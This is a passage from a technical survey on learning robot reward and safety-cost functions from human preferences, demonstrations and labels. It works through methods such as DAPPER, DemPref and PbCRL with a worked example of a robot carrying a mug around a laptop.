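People can also struggle to choose between motions that look quite different. If a labeller wants the mug to pass the laptop at 25 centimetres, passes at 15 and 35 may seem equally wrong. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, measure this with a four-legged robot. They define how far a trajectory ξ is from the desired behaviour as

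D(ξ) = (1/√n) × Σ |fₖ(ξ) − fₖ*|

where fₖ(ξ) is the value of feature k, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, fₖ* is its desired value and n is the number of features. The ease of choosing between two trajectories, which the researchers call preference discriminability, is the difference between their values of D.

Suppose the robot should hold its body level at a height of 45 centimetres, on a scale from 25 to 65. Heights of 37 and 53 centimetres are equally far from the target, so a pair showing them scores 0. Heights of 45 and 61 centimetres also differ by 16, but that pair scores 0.28 because 45 is the target.

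The researchers showed five people 105 pairs of simulated walks below a reference video of the desired walk. For each pair, participants picked the one they thought was closer to the reference or answered "Can't decide". They couldn't decide about 60% of the time at the lowest scores, but all five could always decide at scores above 0.4. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every score level, and always right at scores above 0.3. Five people are too few to set a general threshold, and the reference video gave them a clearer idea of the target than people answering preference questions usually have.

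DAPPER uses the "Can't decide" answers to train a network that predicts whether a person could choose. After each round of questions, the robot learns a new policy from scratch instead of adjusting the old one, which produces more varied motions. It earns reward both for doing what people seem to prefer and for moving in ways that are easy to compare with its earlier policies:

r = (1 − β) Rᴴ + β Rᴰ

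Here Rᴴ is the learned preference reward and Rᴰ is the predicted ease of comparison. The mixing weight β, which is unrelated to the rationality coefficient, was 0.6. Kadokawa and colleagues used a simulated labeller for the learning tests. At the strictest threshold, the method without Rᴰ needed more than three times as many questions as the method with it. Methods that compared motions from a single policy didn't reach the target within 2,000 questions.

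This reward encourages the robot to try behaviour unlike anything it has done before. A robot carrying a mug, for example, might pass it over the laptop. The researchers limited collisions and unrealistic motion during training, which is sensible for teaching a gait. A team teaching an avoid region would need to allow such motions in simulation, or labellers would have no violations to reject.

### Asking which pair is easier

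*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single pair with a *distinguishability query*. The labeller sees two pairs, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and states a preference only for that one. This makes the question easier and gives information about how strong the preference is.

For an avoid region, it could help locate the boundary. Suppose one pair shows the mug passing the laptop at 10 and 25 centimetres, and the other shows it passing at 25 and 40. A labeller who prefers more distance in both cases gives the same answer twice, and the algorithm can't tell where extra distance stops mattering. If the labeller finds the first pair easier to judge, that suggests

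R(25) − R(10) > R(40) − R(25)

where R(25) is the reward for passing at 25 centimetres. Most of the benefit then comes from the first 15 centimetres of extra distance. Feng and colleagues report faster learning on standard benchmarks, particularly on classical control tasks in which the strength of a preference matters. They expect the format to reduce mental effort.

The inference fails if labellers take "easier" to mean that the difference between the motions is easier to see. A mug that rises 40 centimetres looks very different from one that rises 20, even to someone who doesn't care how high it rises. The question should therefore be, "In which pair is it easier to say which motion is *better*?"

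### One answer for speed and safety

The algorithm can draw the wrong conclusion from a labeller's answer even when the labeller sees both routes clearly. In the earlier example, route A is 2 units shorter than route B but spends 4 time steps over the laptop. Suppose someone values a unit of length at 1 and dislikes each step over the laptop by 0.3. Route A gains 2 for being shorter and loses 1.2 for the crossing, so it scores 0.8 higher than route B, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that this person will choose it 69% of the time. Although this person dislikes the crossing, a single choice of route A is also consistent with not caring about it.

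More answers to the same question would only confirm that route A leads by 0.8, so the algorithm needs pairs in which the time saved varies. If people accept a crossing that saves 2 units but reject one that saves 1, the penalty for 4 steps probably lies between 1 and 2. In data with this kind of ambiguity, crossings win more often when they save more time.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, work out how strongly people must dislike violations before safe trajectories always come out ahead. If a trajectory has L steps and the task reward for one step is never larger than m in size, the penalty K for an unsafe step has to satisfy

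K > 2Lm

The best task score is Lm and the worst is −Lm, so a penalty of more than 2Lm outweighs any difference in task performance. With 12 steps and m = 1, that means a penalty above 24 for each unsafe step. Someone who treats the laptop as forbidden may object that strongly to crossing it, but someone who would accept a brief crossing to save time doesn't.

The obvious remedy is to ask about safety separately, as described in the previous section. Lin and Brown compared answers about safety alone with answers that mixed safety with the labellers' own goals, using simulated labellers in six simulated environments. They learned a reward model from each kind of answer and added it to the reward for a new task. A performance score of 1 matches the task performance of a method that knows the true safety reward, and a violation score of 1 matches the amount of violation when the robot ignores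 safety. The safety-only answers gave an average performance score of 1.04 and a violation score of 0.01, while the mixed answers gave 0.82 and 0.05. The labellers in the mixed condition also had different goals from one another, so the gap isn't due only to combining speed and safety in one answer.

People's answers depend on how the question is worded. If asked "Which is safer?", they may still judge by the risk of spilling coffee. If asked "Which keeps the mug farther from the laptop?", they give a measurement rather than a preference. Asking whether each motion is acceptable near the laptop is a workable compromise.

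### Features that change together

Suppose a lamp stands beside the laptop in every video, so every route over the laptop also passes close to the lamp. Labellers consistently prefer a detour that avoids both. The reward model can fit these preferences with a penalty for crossing the laptop, a penalty for approaching the lamp, or a mixture of the two. If a route has 4 steps near both objects, its total penalty is 4 whether each step is penalised by 1 for the laptop, 1 for the lamp, or 0.5 for each.

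An algorithm that prefers small weights will split the penalty equally. If someone then moves the lamp to another room, the penalty for crossing the laptop is 2. The detour is 2 units longer than Route A, so the robot no longer has any reason to take it.

Researchers call this *causal confusion*, because the model assigns reward to something that accompanies the cause of a preference instead of the cause itself. Tien, He and colleagues studied it systematically on simulated benchmark tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). Their reward models predicted held-out preferences with very little error, yet policies trained with these models behaved badly. Training led the policies into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the models gave high scores but the true reward was low. The problem became worse when the researchers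 added irrelevant features that correlated with good behaviour, put errors into the preference answers or hid part of the state from the model.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check, doesn't show whether a model has learned to avoid the right object. If the lamp stands beside the laptop in those comparisons too, a model that has learned to avoid only the lamp will still predict every answer correctly. More comparisons from the same desk don't help, because the ambiguity comes from the choice of pairs and not from errors in the labellers' answers.

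The team can resolve the ambiguity with one well-chosen pair of videos. They move the lamp away from the laptop, then record the mug passing close to the lamp in one video and over the laptop in the other. A labeller who cares about the laptop will choose the first. Before recruiting labellers, the team should tabulate how the features differ within each pair. If the differences in two features almost always have the same sign, the team should add pairs in which the signs differ. This works only for features the team has thought to measure. A model that takes camera images as input could rely on a shadow or the colour of the desk, and the team would have to vary the scene widely to find out.

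Telling labellers to focus on one feature, as the previous section describes, helps the algorithm interpret an answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer was due to the laptop or to a lamp that nobody has mentioned.

### Judging the decisions or the result

Preferences between short clips are also ambiguous because the clips can begin in different situations. For example, two clips might each last 3 steps. In the first, the mug starts beside the laptop with a clear way around, but the arm moves it towards the laptop and stops just short. In the second, the mug starts over the laptop and the arm takes the best way out. Only the second clip contains violations, with 2 steps over the laptop, but a labeller may well prefer it because the robot is doing the right thing.

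The standard model assumes that people add up the reward inside each clip, a quantity called the *partial return*. Under the alternative, people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how much worse its decisions were than the best ones available. In the form that Lin and Brown give, the score of a clip is

Σ A*(sₜ, aₜ) = Σ (Q*(sₜ, aₜ) − V*(sₜ))

V*(sₜ) is the most reward the robot can still collect from state sₜ. Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the most it can collect if it first takes action aₜ. A perfect decision scores 0 and any other decision scores less. If the robot's motion is predictable and later rewards count in full, the sum simplifies to

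partial return + V*(last state) − V*(first state)

Suppose each step adds a penalty of 1 and each step over the laptop adds a further 5. In the first clip, the mug starts 12 steps from its goal by the safe route and ends 15 steps away.

| Clip | Partial return | Score based on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Outside, moving towards the laptop | −3 | −3 − 15 + 12 = −6 |
| Already over it, taking the best way out | −3 − 10 = −13 | 0 |

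The first clip is better by 10 under partial return, but the second is better by 6 under regret. If the labeller judges decisions but the algorithm assumes partial return, the algorithm treats a choice of the second clip as evidence that being over the laptop is better than being beside it.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the two assumptions in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022). People compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a simple grid world, and regret predicted their answers better than partial return did. Rewards learned under the regret model also led to policies that better matched people's interests. However, a grid world is much simpler than a robot arm, and labellers can judge regret only if they know what the robot could have done instead. Someone who has never used a seven-joint arm may not know that it could have lifted the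 mug away.

The effect of a wrong assumption depends on how the designer uses the learned scores. According to Lin and Brown, an algorithm that assumes partial return but receives regret-based answers approximately learns A*, and a policy that maximises A* is still the best policy for the true reward. The robot may therefore behave correctly on the task it was taught. But A* gives a low score to the step that enters the avoid region and a score of 0 to the steps that leave by the best route, even while the mug is still over the laptop. A designer who used these scores as a cost function for a different task could leave the inside of the region unpenalised.

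Designers can try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, tested three ways of doing this. Labellers either saw the quantities that determine preferences under the chosen model, received training in that model, or answered a reworded question. All three had a significant effect. Displaying the quantities requires already knowing the reward, so only training and rewording are practical when the team is trying to learn it.

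A simpler precaution is to show whole attempts that start in the same state and end at the goal. Both attempts then have the same V* at the start and a V* of 0 at the end, so the two models rank them identically. If the videos have to be short, they should at least start from the same position.

### Violations that the camera hides

In a side view, a mug 3 centimetres behind the laptop's screen can look the same as one 20 centimetres behind it. Labellers who can't see the gap will choose by what they can see, such as which route is shorter.

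Suppose 100 pairs each contain one route that enters the region and one that avoids it, but the camera shows the robot entering the region in only 60 of them. Labellers choose the safe route in those 60 and the shorter, unsafe one in the other 40. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores the safe route only 0.41 higher, although the labellers would have chosen it every time with a clear view. Asking 1,000 more people to watch the same videos would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it, because the videos would still not show the violation in the other 40 pairs.

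When the camera view hides a violation, repeating the question doesn't expose the problem, because labellers miss the same violation again. The best evidence is the robot's log, which records its distance to the laptop. If labellers agree with one another but often choose trajectories that pass very close to the laptop, the team can check the view by showing some of those pairs from above. If the answers change, the original camera angle is the likely cause.

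The "cannot tell" answer described earlier is more useful if labellers also give a reason. In *TasteRoute* (2026), a paper on choosing between AI video generators, people who answer "cannot judge" pick a reason from a list that includes a playback problem, an unclear prompt and both videos being unacceptable. A list for comparing robot behaviour should also include a blocked view.

DAPPER records the same answer for pairs whose clips are equally good and pairs that are hard to rank, and CLARIFY leaves skipped pairs out of the reward data. This could do harm when the labeller can't see a violation. If a labeller skips a pair because the laptop's screen hides a contact, CLARIFY would learn to treat the clip with the contact as similar to one showing a safe pass, and would become less likely to show such a pair again.

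### Labellers who want different things

Labellers may still disagree when they all see the motions clearly and interpret the question the same way. Suppose half of them want the shortest route that leaves a gap of at least 10 centimetres, while the other half want at least 30. If the robot shows passes at 12 and 32 centimetres, the answers split evenly. An algorithm that pools them will rate the two passes equally, as if people were indifferent, even though every labeller has a preference. Repeating the question to the same people distinguishes the two cases, because only labellers who are guessing change their answers.

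Lin and Brown consider a more favourable case, in which labellers want different things from the task but agree on what is unsafe. They write each person's reward as

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

where z stands for the person's own goals. The shared part is −K for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. One labeller may want the mug delivered quickly and another may want it carried slowly, but neither wants it over the laptop. If K is as large as the condition above requires, a single reward model trained on unlimited answers from everyone ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

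The model also learns the goals of whoever contributed the most answers. Lin and Brown prove that the fitted ranking becomes identical to one group's ranking once that group's share of the data exceeds

(M − 1) / (N + M)

Here M is the number of trajectories, and N is the smallest number of trajectories that the group ranks between any pair that labellers disagree about. With M = 20, a share above 63% is enough for the group to dominate if N = 10, and a share above 95% is enough if N = 0. These shares are not always necessary, so a smaller group may also dominate.

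In a test with simulated labellers, one goal had ten times as much data as the others. In one environment, most answers favoured standing still over moving fast, and all the labellers wanted to avoid certain areas. The reward model learned to prefer safe trajectories, but it also gave too much reward to slow ones. A robot trained to deliver coffee with such a model would stay away from a laptop, but it might also move slowly for reasons unrelated to safety.

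The proposed remedy is to learn a set of skills, each suited to one inferred kind of labeller, and have the robot combine them to do a new task. Since every group avoided the unsafe states, each skill should avoid them too. Two versions of the method performed 93% and 92% as well as a method that knew the true safety reward. Their violations were 3% and 2% of those of a robot that ignored safety. The imbalance in the data changed these averages by less than 0.02, but it changed the results by at least 0.1 for the method that adds the pooled reward model to the task reward.

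The method didn't improve safety everywhere. In the Reach environment, one version had a cost of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an equal mix of the pooled reward and the task reward. Randomly flipping some answers increased violations but hardly changed task performance. A team that monitored only task success would therefore miss the effect of careless labelling on the avoid region.

The main uncertainty is whether real labellers share a definition of "unsafe". The kitchen study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, described at the beginning, found that people wanted different distances from the same stove. When people disagree about the boundary itself, the algorithm can't find a shared one, and somebody has to decide whose distance the robot will follow. For a laptop, the owner could decide. In a shared workspace, the team might use the largest distance that anyone asks for, which would make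 routes longer.

### Diagnosing ambiguous answers

Several of these causes can produce the same 50–50 split, so the overall share of answers is a poor guide to the cause. A team can learn more from repeated pairs, the robot's log and each labeller's individual record.

| Symptom | Likely source | Next question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The same person reverses their answer when the distances are nearly equal | The motions look alike | "In which of these two pairs is it easier to say which motion is better?" |
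| People can't choose between two very different routes | Both are equally far from what they want | "What would you change about each one?" |
| Crossings win more often when they save more time | One answer mixes speed and safety | "Is each of these acceptable near the laptop?" |
| The model predicts unused answers well but fails after someone rearranges the desk | Two features always changed together | "Which is better?", for a pair that sets the two features against each other |
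| A clip that starts inside the region beats one that stays outside | People are judging decisions | "Which is better?", for whole attempts from the same starting position |
| Labellers agree with one another but favour routes that the log records as too close | The camera hides the violation | "Can you see the gap between the mug and the laptop?", with a second view |
| Each person answers repeated pairs consistently, but people disagree with one another | They want different things | "What is the closest pass you would accept?", to each person separately |

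## Fitting one reward or cost to demonstrations and preferences

To get a reward or cost that the robot can act on, teams usually apply the belief updates described earlier to the demonstrations and comparisons together.

### The combined posterior

Bıyık and colleagues use the demonstrations to form a first belief about the weights ω, then update it after every comparison. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each set of weights given all the data:

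b(ω) ∝ P(ω) × Π P(ξᵢ | ω) × Π P(qⱼ | Qⱼ, ω)

P(ω) is the prior, meaning how plausible the weights were before any data. The first product multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrations ξᵢ, and the second multiplies the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the answers qⱼ to the questions Qⱼ. The sign ∝ means the algorithm rescales the results to add up to 1.

For example, suppose a route's reward is minus its length, minus w for each time step inside the avoid region above a laptop. At first, w is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 3. The operator then demonstrates route B, which is 12 units long and avoids the region, instead of route A, which is 10 units long and spends 4 steps inside it. With a rationality coefficient of 0.5, the probability of choosing B over A is 27% if w is 0, 73% if w is 1 and 99% if w is 3. The operator is then asked to compare two routes across a second table, where the detour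 adds 8 units and the direct route spends 3 steps inside the region, and prefers the direct route.

| w | Before any data | After the demonstration | After the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 | 33% | 37% | 58% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 21% |

The demonstration suggests that the person minds the crossing, but the comparison suggests that they would rather cross than take a detour of 8 units.

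Multiplying the probabilities treats every demonstration and answer as independent, so the formula overcounts an operator's habitual detours. A low rationality coefficient for demonstrations reduces this effect. Bıyık and colleagues use 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. With these values, a trajectory whose reward is 2 higher than another's is only 4% more likely to be demonstrated, but 7.4 times as likely to be chosen when the two are compared.

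Their formula for the first belief also leaves out the denominator of the demonstration model, the sum over every trajectory the person could have chosen:

b₀(ω) ∝ P(ω) exp(β ω · Σ Φ(ξᵢ))

This is much easier to calculate, but in the mug example it gives no information about w. Route B never enters the region, so its reward is −12 whatever w is. The evidence that the person minds the crossing is their rejection of a shorter route, which appears only in the denominator. When β is small, subtracting each feature's average over the available routes approximately restores the missing term.

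The order of demonstrations and preferences affects which questions the robot asks, but it doesn't change the posterior for a given set of data. Bıyık and colleagues prove that if the robot chooses questions by information gain, collecting demonstrations first provides at least as much information as collecting them last.

### The DemPref user study

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method, called DemPref, and tested it in simulations of driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm. DemPref learned as much about the reward from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as a method without demonstrations learned from 30 comparisons in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching.

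More demonstrations didn't always help. In the arm task, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one, though better than starting with none. Palan and colleagues attribute the drop to lower-quality demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for an arm. Several poor demonstrations can lead the algorithm to assign high probability to the wrong weights, which the comparisons then have to correct.

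The researchers also asked 15 people to train a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its gripper low. Each participant used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants steered the gripper with a keyboard. The researchers then trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward, ran it on the real robot in a rearranged scene, and showed the participants three attempts from each system.

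Participants thought the robot trained with both demonstrations and comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that system for future use (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to control the robot, which probably hurt the system that relied entirely on demonstrations. However, they didn't find the combined system significantly easier. It took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants waited about 11 minutes for 15 questions. It also chose questions by volume removal, the older method that can produce pairs people can't tell apart.

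The system that used only demonstrations sometimes learned to avoid the block too strongly. In one test scene, the block was closer to the robot than in training, and the robot didn't try to reach the goal. The learned penalty for approaching the block outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. Five demonstrations in a scene with an easy way around the block provide little evidence about how large a penalty is too large. The combined system had this problem much less, but the study wasn't designed to find out why.

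Palan and colleagues also proposed including the demonstration in every question, though they didn't use this in the user study. The labeller ranks the demonstration against two new trajectories, and the best of the three is carried into the next question. In simulation, this helped most when the first demonstration was poor. It could help teach an avoid region because the labeller would usually have at least one acceptable route to choose, even if both new ones crossed the laptop.

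### Solving the mug example

Suppose the reward is −length − w × (steps inside the region). Route A has length 10 and takes 4 steps inside, so it scores −10 − 4w. Route B has length 12 and stays outside, so it scores −12. The difference, B minus A, is 4w − 2, so a preference for route B implies only that w is above 0.5.

On the second table, the detour adds 8 units to avoid 3 steps inside the region, so the robot takes it only if 3w is greater than 8, or w is above about 2.67. If the robot learned a w of 1 from the first table, it would match the person's choice there but still carry the mug over the laptop on the second.

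The share of people who choose route B gives a more precise estimate of w, if the model of their errors is right. With rationality fixed at 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts

P(B ≻ A) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − 4w))

The best-fitting w is about 0.6 if 60% of answers favour B, and about 1.05 if 90% do. To reach 2.67, B would need 5,800 answers for every one that favours A. Ordinary mistakes in answering would make that ratio impossible even if everyone objected strongly to the crossing.

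If every answer favours B, raising w always improves the fit, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite. If the prior is proportional to exp(−w/m), where m is its mean, the most probable value of w depends on both m and the number of answers.

| Unanimous answers for B | Most probable w if m = 1 | Most probable w if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| 1,000 | 2.57 | 3.15 |

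Making m ten times larger has the same effect as collecting ten times as many answers. With 1,000 answers, the designer's choice of prior determines whether the robot crosses the laptop on the second table. Asking people directly about the second table works far better. If m is 1 and ten people all prefer the detour at that table, the most probable w is 3.8.

### Carelessness and weak concern

Careless people with strong preferences can give the same answers as careful people with mild ones. The model predicts that people choose B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(4w − 2))), where β is the rationality coefficient and w is the penalty. If 60% of people choose B, the implied penalty can be very different depending on β.

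| Assumed β | w that fits 60% agreement | What the robot does on the second table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Crosses the laptop |
| 0.1 | 1.51 | Crosses the laptop |
| 0.04 | 3.03 | Goes around |

To tell these cases apart, the team can estimate carelessness from a pair that doesn't involve the laptop, such as two routes of 12 and 14 units that both stay well away from it. If a unit of length is worth 1, as throughout this example, the shorter route should win 88% of the time at β = 1, 55% at β = 0.1 and 52% at β = 0.04. This works only if people pay similar attention to length and to the laptop. Someone who closely watches the distance to the laptop may barely notice two extra units of length.

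### When a feature is missing

So far the example has assumed that people dislike length. If the algorithm has to learn the weight for length too, unanimous answers for B can lead it to the wrong one. Bıyık and colleagues require the squares of the weights to add up to no more than 1. Under that limit, the weights that best explain the answers are −0.89 for each step inside the region and +0.45 for each unit of length. The weight for length is positive, as if people liked long routes, because the algorithm attributes part of the preference for B to its extra length. Adding a pair that differs only in length would correct this.

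The problem is worse if the designer forgot to include the laptop as a feature. The robot then attributes the preference for B entirely to length, and every further answer for B strengthens the mistake. On a desk where the longer route crosses the laptop, the robot would prefer that route.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) tested DemPref with 500 simulated people, who each wanted a robot arm to balance its distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above a table. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and then answered 10 comparisons. DemPref did better than Mehta and Losey's own method when it had all three features. When they removed one feature, DemPref got worse as it received more preferences, because it fitted every answer using only the remaining two.

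Their own method uses no predefined features and trains neural networks to predict reward directly from the robot's state. It makes smoothly bent copies of each demonstration and trains the networks to score the original higher, as if a person had compared them. It then adds the real comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. When DemPref was missing one feature, this method ended up with better trajectories than DemPref.

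The bent copies introduce a different risk, because the method assumes the person's own motion is better than nearby alternatives. If the mug clips the corner of the laptop in a demonstration, some of the copies will miss the corner, and the networks will learn to score those copies below the demonstration. Comparisons can correct this only if they include a motion that narrowly misses the corner.

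The researchers also tested their method with five people, who each taught a real robot arm to stay away from them while it moved to a goal. They gave two demonstrations by hand, two physical corrections and two comparisons. The resulting motion was closer to the intended behaviour than that of three other methods that also learned without predefined features. This is encouraging for avoid regions that nobody has described in advance, but the sample was small, and the test doesn't show how much the comparisons contributed.

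### From an order to a safety limit

Even with the right features, comparisons alone can't show whether the robot is within its budget, because adding the same amount to every trajectory's cost leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged.

Safety labels supply the missing reference point. Li and colleagues, in their paper on constraint inference, define the learned cost C(ξ) so that a trajectory exactly at the limit has a cost of 0. The probability that a labeller calls a trajectory safe is then

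P(ξ is safe) = σ(−C(ξ))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A trajectory with a cost of −2 has an 88% chance of receiving a safe label, and one with a cost of 2 has a 12% chance.

Their method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), appeared in 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It trains a neural network to predict cost by minimising the sum of three *losses*, which measure how poorly the network's predictions meet the designer's aims. When a person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂, the comparison loss is

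L_pair = −log σ(C(ξ₂) − C(ξ₁))

The safety loss depends on the trajectory's label:

L_safe = −log σ(−C(ξ)) if the label is safe

L_safe = −log σ(C(ξ) − δ) if the label is unsafe

Here δ is the width of the *dead zone*, a gap above the limit that unsafe trajectories have to clear. Setting δ to 0 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The third loss encourages the network to give different trajectories clearly different costs:

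L_SNR = −ζ Var(C) / H(μ)

Var(C) is the variance of the predicted costs in a batch, H(μ) is the entropy of the preference labels, and ζ sets the strength of the effect. The name refers to the signal-to-noise ratio, with variance as the signal and entropy as the noise. If costs vary too little, a policy gets little guidance about which changes would make it safer.

### Why an ordinary fit underestimates severe violations

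Real costs are often *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very bad runs account for much of the total. Suppose the limit on average cost is 2. Nine runs out of ten have a cost of 0, but in the tenth the arm hits the laptop and gets caught on it, for a cost of 30. The average is 3, so the policy breaks the limit.

A network can classify all ten runs correctly and still make an unsafe policy appear safe. Suppose it gives each of the nine safe runs a cost of −2 and the bad run a cost of 4, measured from the limit. The average is then −1.4, which is below the limit. Training does little to raise the bad run's cost to its true value of 28, because the safety loss on that run is already only 0.018. Comparisons don't help much either, since the network already ranks the bad run well below the others. Li and colleagues describe the distribution of costs learned by the ordinary model as roughly symmetric,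 without the long tail of severe violations.

The dead zone strengthens the push to raise the cost of unsafe runs. For an unsafe run with a predicted cost of 1, a dead zone of δ = 1 nearly doubles that push, from 0.27 to 0.5. With the same starting point and step size, training on the safety loss with a dead zone provably gives every unsafe run a higher cost than training on the ordinary loss does.

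Their proof doesn't show that the higher costs are accurate. In the example, the bad run's cost would have to rise from 4 to above 18 for the average to exceed the limit, but a dead zone of 1 would raise that cost by only about 1. The support for the dead zone therefore comes mainly from experiments.

The dead zone also affects how the method handles disagreement between labellers. With the safety loss alone, an ordinary fit classifies a trajectory as unsafe once more than half of its labels are unsafe. This threshold drops to about 41% with δ = 1 and about 36% with δ = 2. The lower threshold favours more cautious labellers, which may be sensible near a laptop, but it also gives mistaken unsafe labels more influence.

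### Benchmark results for PbCRL

Li and colleagues first trained the cost network on existing data, then collected a smaller number of new labels while the policy was learning. During the second stage, the algorithm adjusts δ so that the share of runs predicted to be unsafe matches the share labeled unsafe. This corrects errors in the predicted frequency of violations, but not necessarily in their predicted severity.

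They tested PbCRL on six simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In three of these, robots had to reach a target, push an object or press a button while avoiding obstacles. The table compares PbCRL with a version of the ordinary Bradley–Terry approach and with a method given the true cost. Each cell gives the average true cost, then the average total reward.

| Task and cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Ordinary Bradley–Terry |
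|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 27.0 / 24.3 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 / 4.8 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 41.9 / 4.1 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 50.8 / 9.0 |

PbCRL stayed within the limit on all three tasks, while the ordinary approach exceeded it by 20% to 35%. PbCRL earned almost as much reward as the method given the true cost on two tasks, but about a third less on Push. The distribution of its learned costs was also closer to the true one than the ordinary approach's was. On Goal, the distance was 16.8, compared with 42.7.

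The advantage was smaller on the three walking and running tasks, which limited the robot's speed. PbCRL met the cost limit of 5 on all three. The ordinary approach slightly exceeded it on two, but met it on the third and earned more reward there than PbCRL. In two simulated driving tasks with a cost limit of 0.1, PbCRL's average costs were 0.07 and 0.08.

The results depended on the settings. On Goal and Push, δ = 1 worked best, while 0.1 made little difference and 2 made the robot too cautious. On Goal, removing the signal-to-noise loss reduced the final reward from 23.4 to 20.7, and making it ten times stronger than the chosen setting reduced the reward to 6.5. A team working with a real robot can't measure the true cost, so it would have to choose the settings using labels.

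Training the cost network only on existing data, without new labels, gave a true cost of 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both above the limit. As a policy learns, it moves into situations that the old data didn't cover, so someone has to keep labelling its behaviour.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistencies. The benchmark therefore shows that the dead zone can reduce underestimation when the labels are right, but it doesn't test wrong labels. Suppose a labeller misses a contact hidden behind the laptop's screen and marks the run as safe. That label would push the run's cost below the limit, and the dead zone wouldn't counteract this because it changes the loss only for unsafe labels.

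### Adding margins between groups

A person can also say how much worse one trajectory is than another. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) includes such scaled comparisons among the forms of feedback a robot can learn from. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) applies a similar idea to groups of trajectories. A person sorts the trajectories into groups such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then estimates the relative sizes of the gaps between the groups.

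The algorithm assumes that the reward for the task is known and looks for the penalties. It gives each feature a switch that says whether it is a constraint, and a weight that sets the size of the penalty. If ξ₁ is in a better group than ξ₂, the probability of that ordering is

P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = exp(β r̄(ξ₁) − m) / (exp(β r̄(ξ₁) − m) + exp(β r̄(ξ₂)))

where r̄ is the average reward per time step and m is the *margin* for those two groups. With β = 1, the better trajectory needs a lead of m just to reach 50%, so a larger margin pushes the groups farther apart. The algorithm repeatedly changes one switch or weight at random. It keeps every change that improves the fit and some that don't, which lets it explore many possible combinations without training a new policy each time.

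Margins set the scale of the penalties, but they don't set a limit, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the margins. In this method, the known task reward fixes the zero point, since a trajectory that violates no constraint receives no penalty. A designer can then set a limit between the penalties of the acceptable and dangerous groups.

In one simulated test, a moving point had to avoid two areas with true penalties of 10 and 100. The 180 trajectories were sorted into 60 good, 60 bad and 60 very bad ones. Without margins, the algorithm identified both areas as constraints but underestimated the larger penalty. It was then given the information that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad groups. The algorithm tried different margins until the learned rewards roughly matched this ratio, and the estimated penalties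 improved substantially.

Sorting trajectories into three groups of 60 is efficient because it provides 10,800 comparisons, but putting one good trajectory in the worst group by mistake would make 120 of them wrong. Averaging over time steps can also hide a violation. Four steps inside the region count five times as much in a 20-step trajectory as in a 100-step one, even though the laptop is equally at risk.

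Papadimitriou and Brown also tested whether the method could find a boundary whose position was unknown. With 100 good and 100 bad trajectories from a simulated running robot, the average squared error was 0.07, compared with 70 for an earlier method called Inverse Constraint Learning. The earlier method had less information because its 200 demonstrations weren't sorted into good and bad. With 20 trajectories in each group, the new method's error rose to 51 and varied widely between runs. Trained policies produced all the trajectories, so the results don't show how well people can sort motions or judge the gaps.

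Errors in judging the gaps can change what the robot does. Suppose a third route in the mug example, D, is 11 units long and passes through the region for 1 step. Route B scores better than D by w − 1, and D scores better than route A by 3w − 1. If a person says the second gap is four times the first, w must be 3, and the robot will go around the laptop on the second table. If they say five times, w must be 2, and the robot will carry the mug over the laptop.

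## Testing the learned reward before relying on it

Rewards with penalties of w = 2 and w = 3 for each step over the laptop both rank route B above route A, so testing them on that pair can't tell them apart. Yet only w = 3 makes the robot take the detour on the second table. The usual test of a reward model has the same weakness. A team holds back some labelled pairs while fitting the model, then measures *held-out accuracy*, the share of those pairs in which the model gives the higher reward to the trajectory people preferred.

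### What held-out accuracy misses

When most held-out pairs are easy, they dominate the average accuracy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs compare a clean delivery with a dropped mug, and the other 100 compare a pass at 10 centimetres from the laptop with one at 15. Model X gets 99% of the easy pairs and 50% of the close ones right, so its overall accuracy is 94.1%. Model Y gets 95% of the easy pairs and 80% of the close ones right, for an overall accuracy of 93.5%. A team that chooses by overall accuracy would pick Model X, even though it does no better than chance near the boundary.

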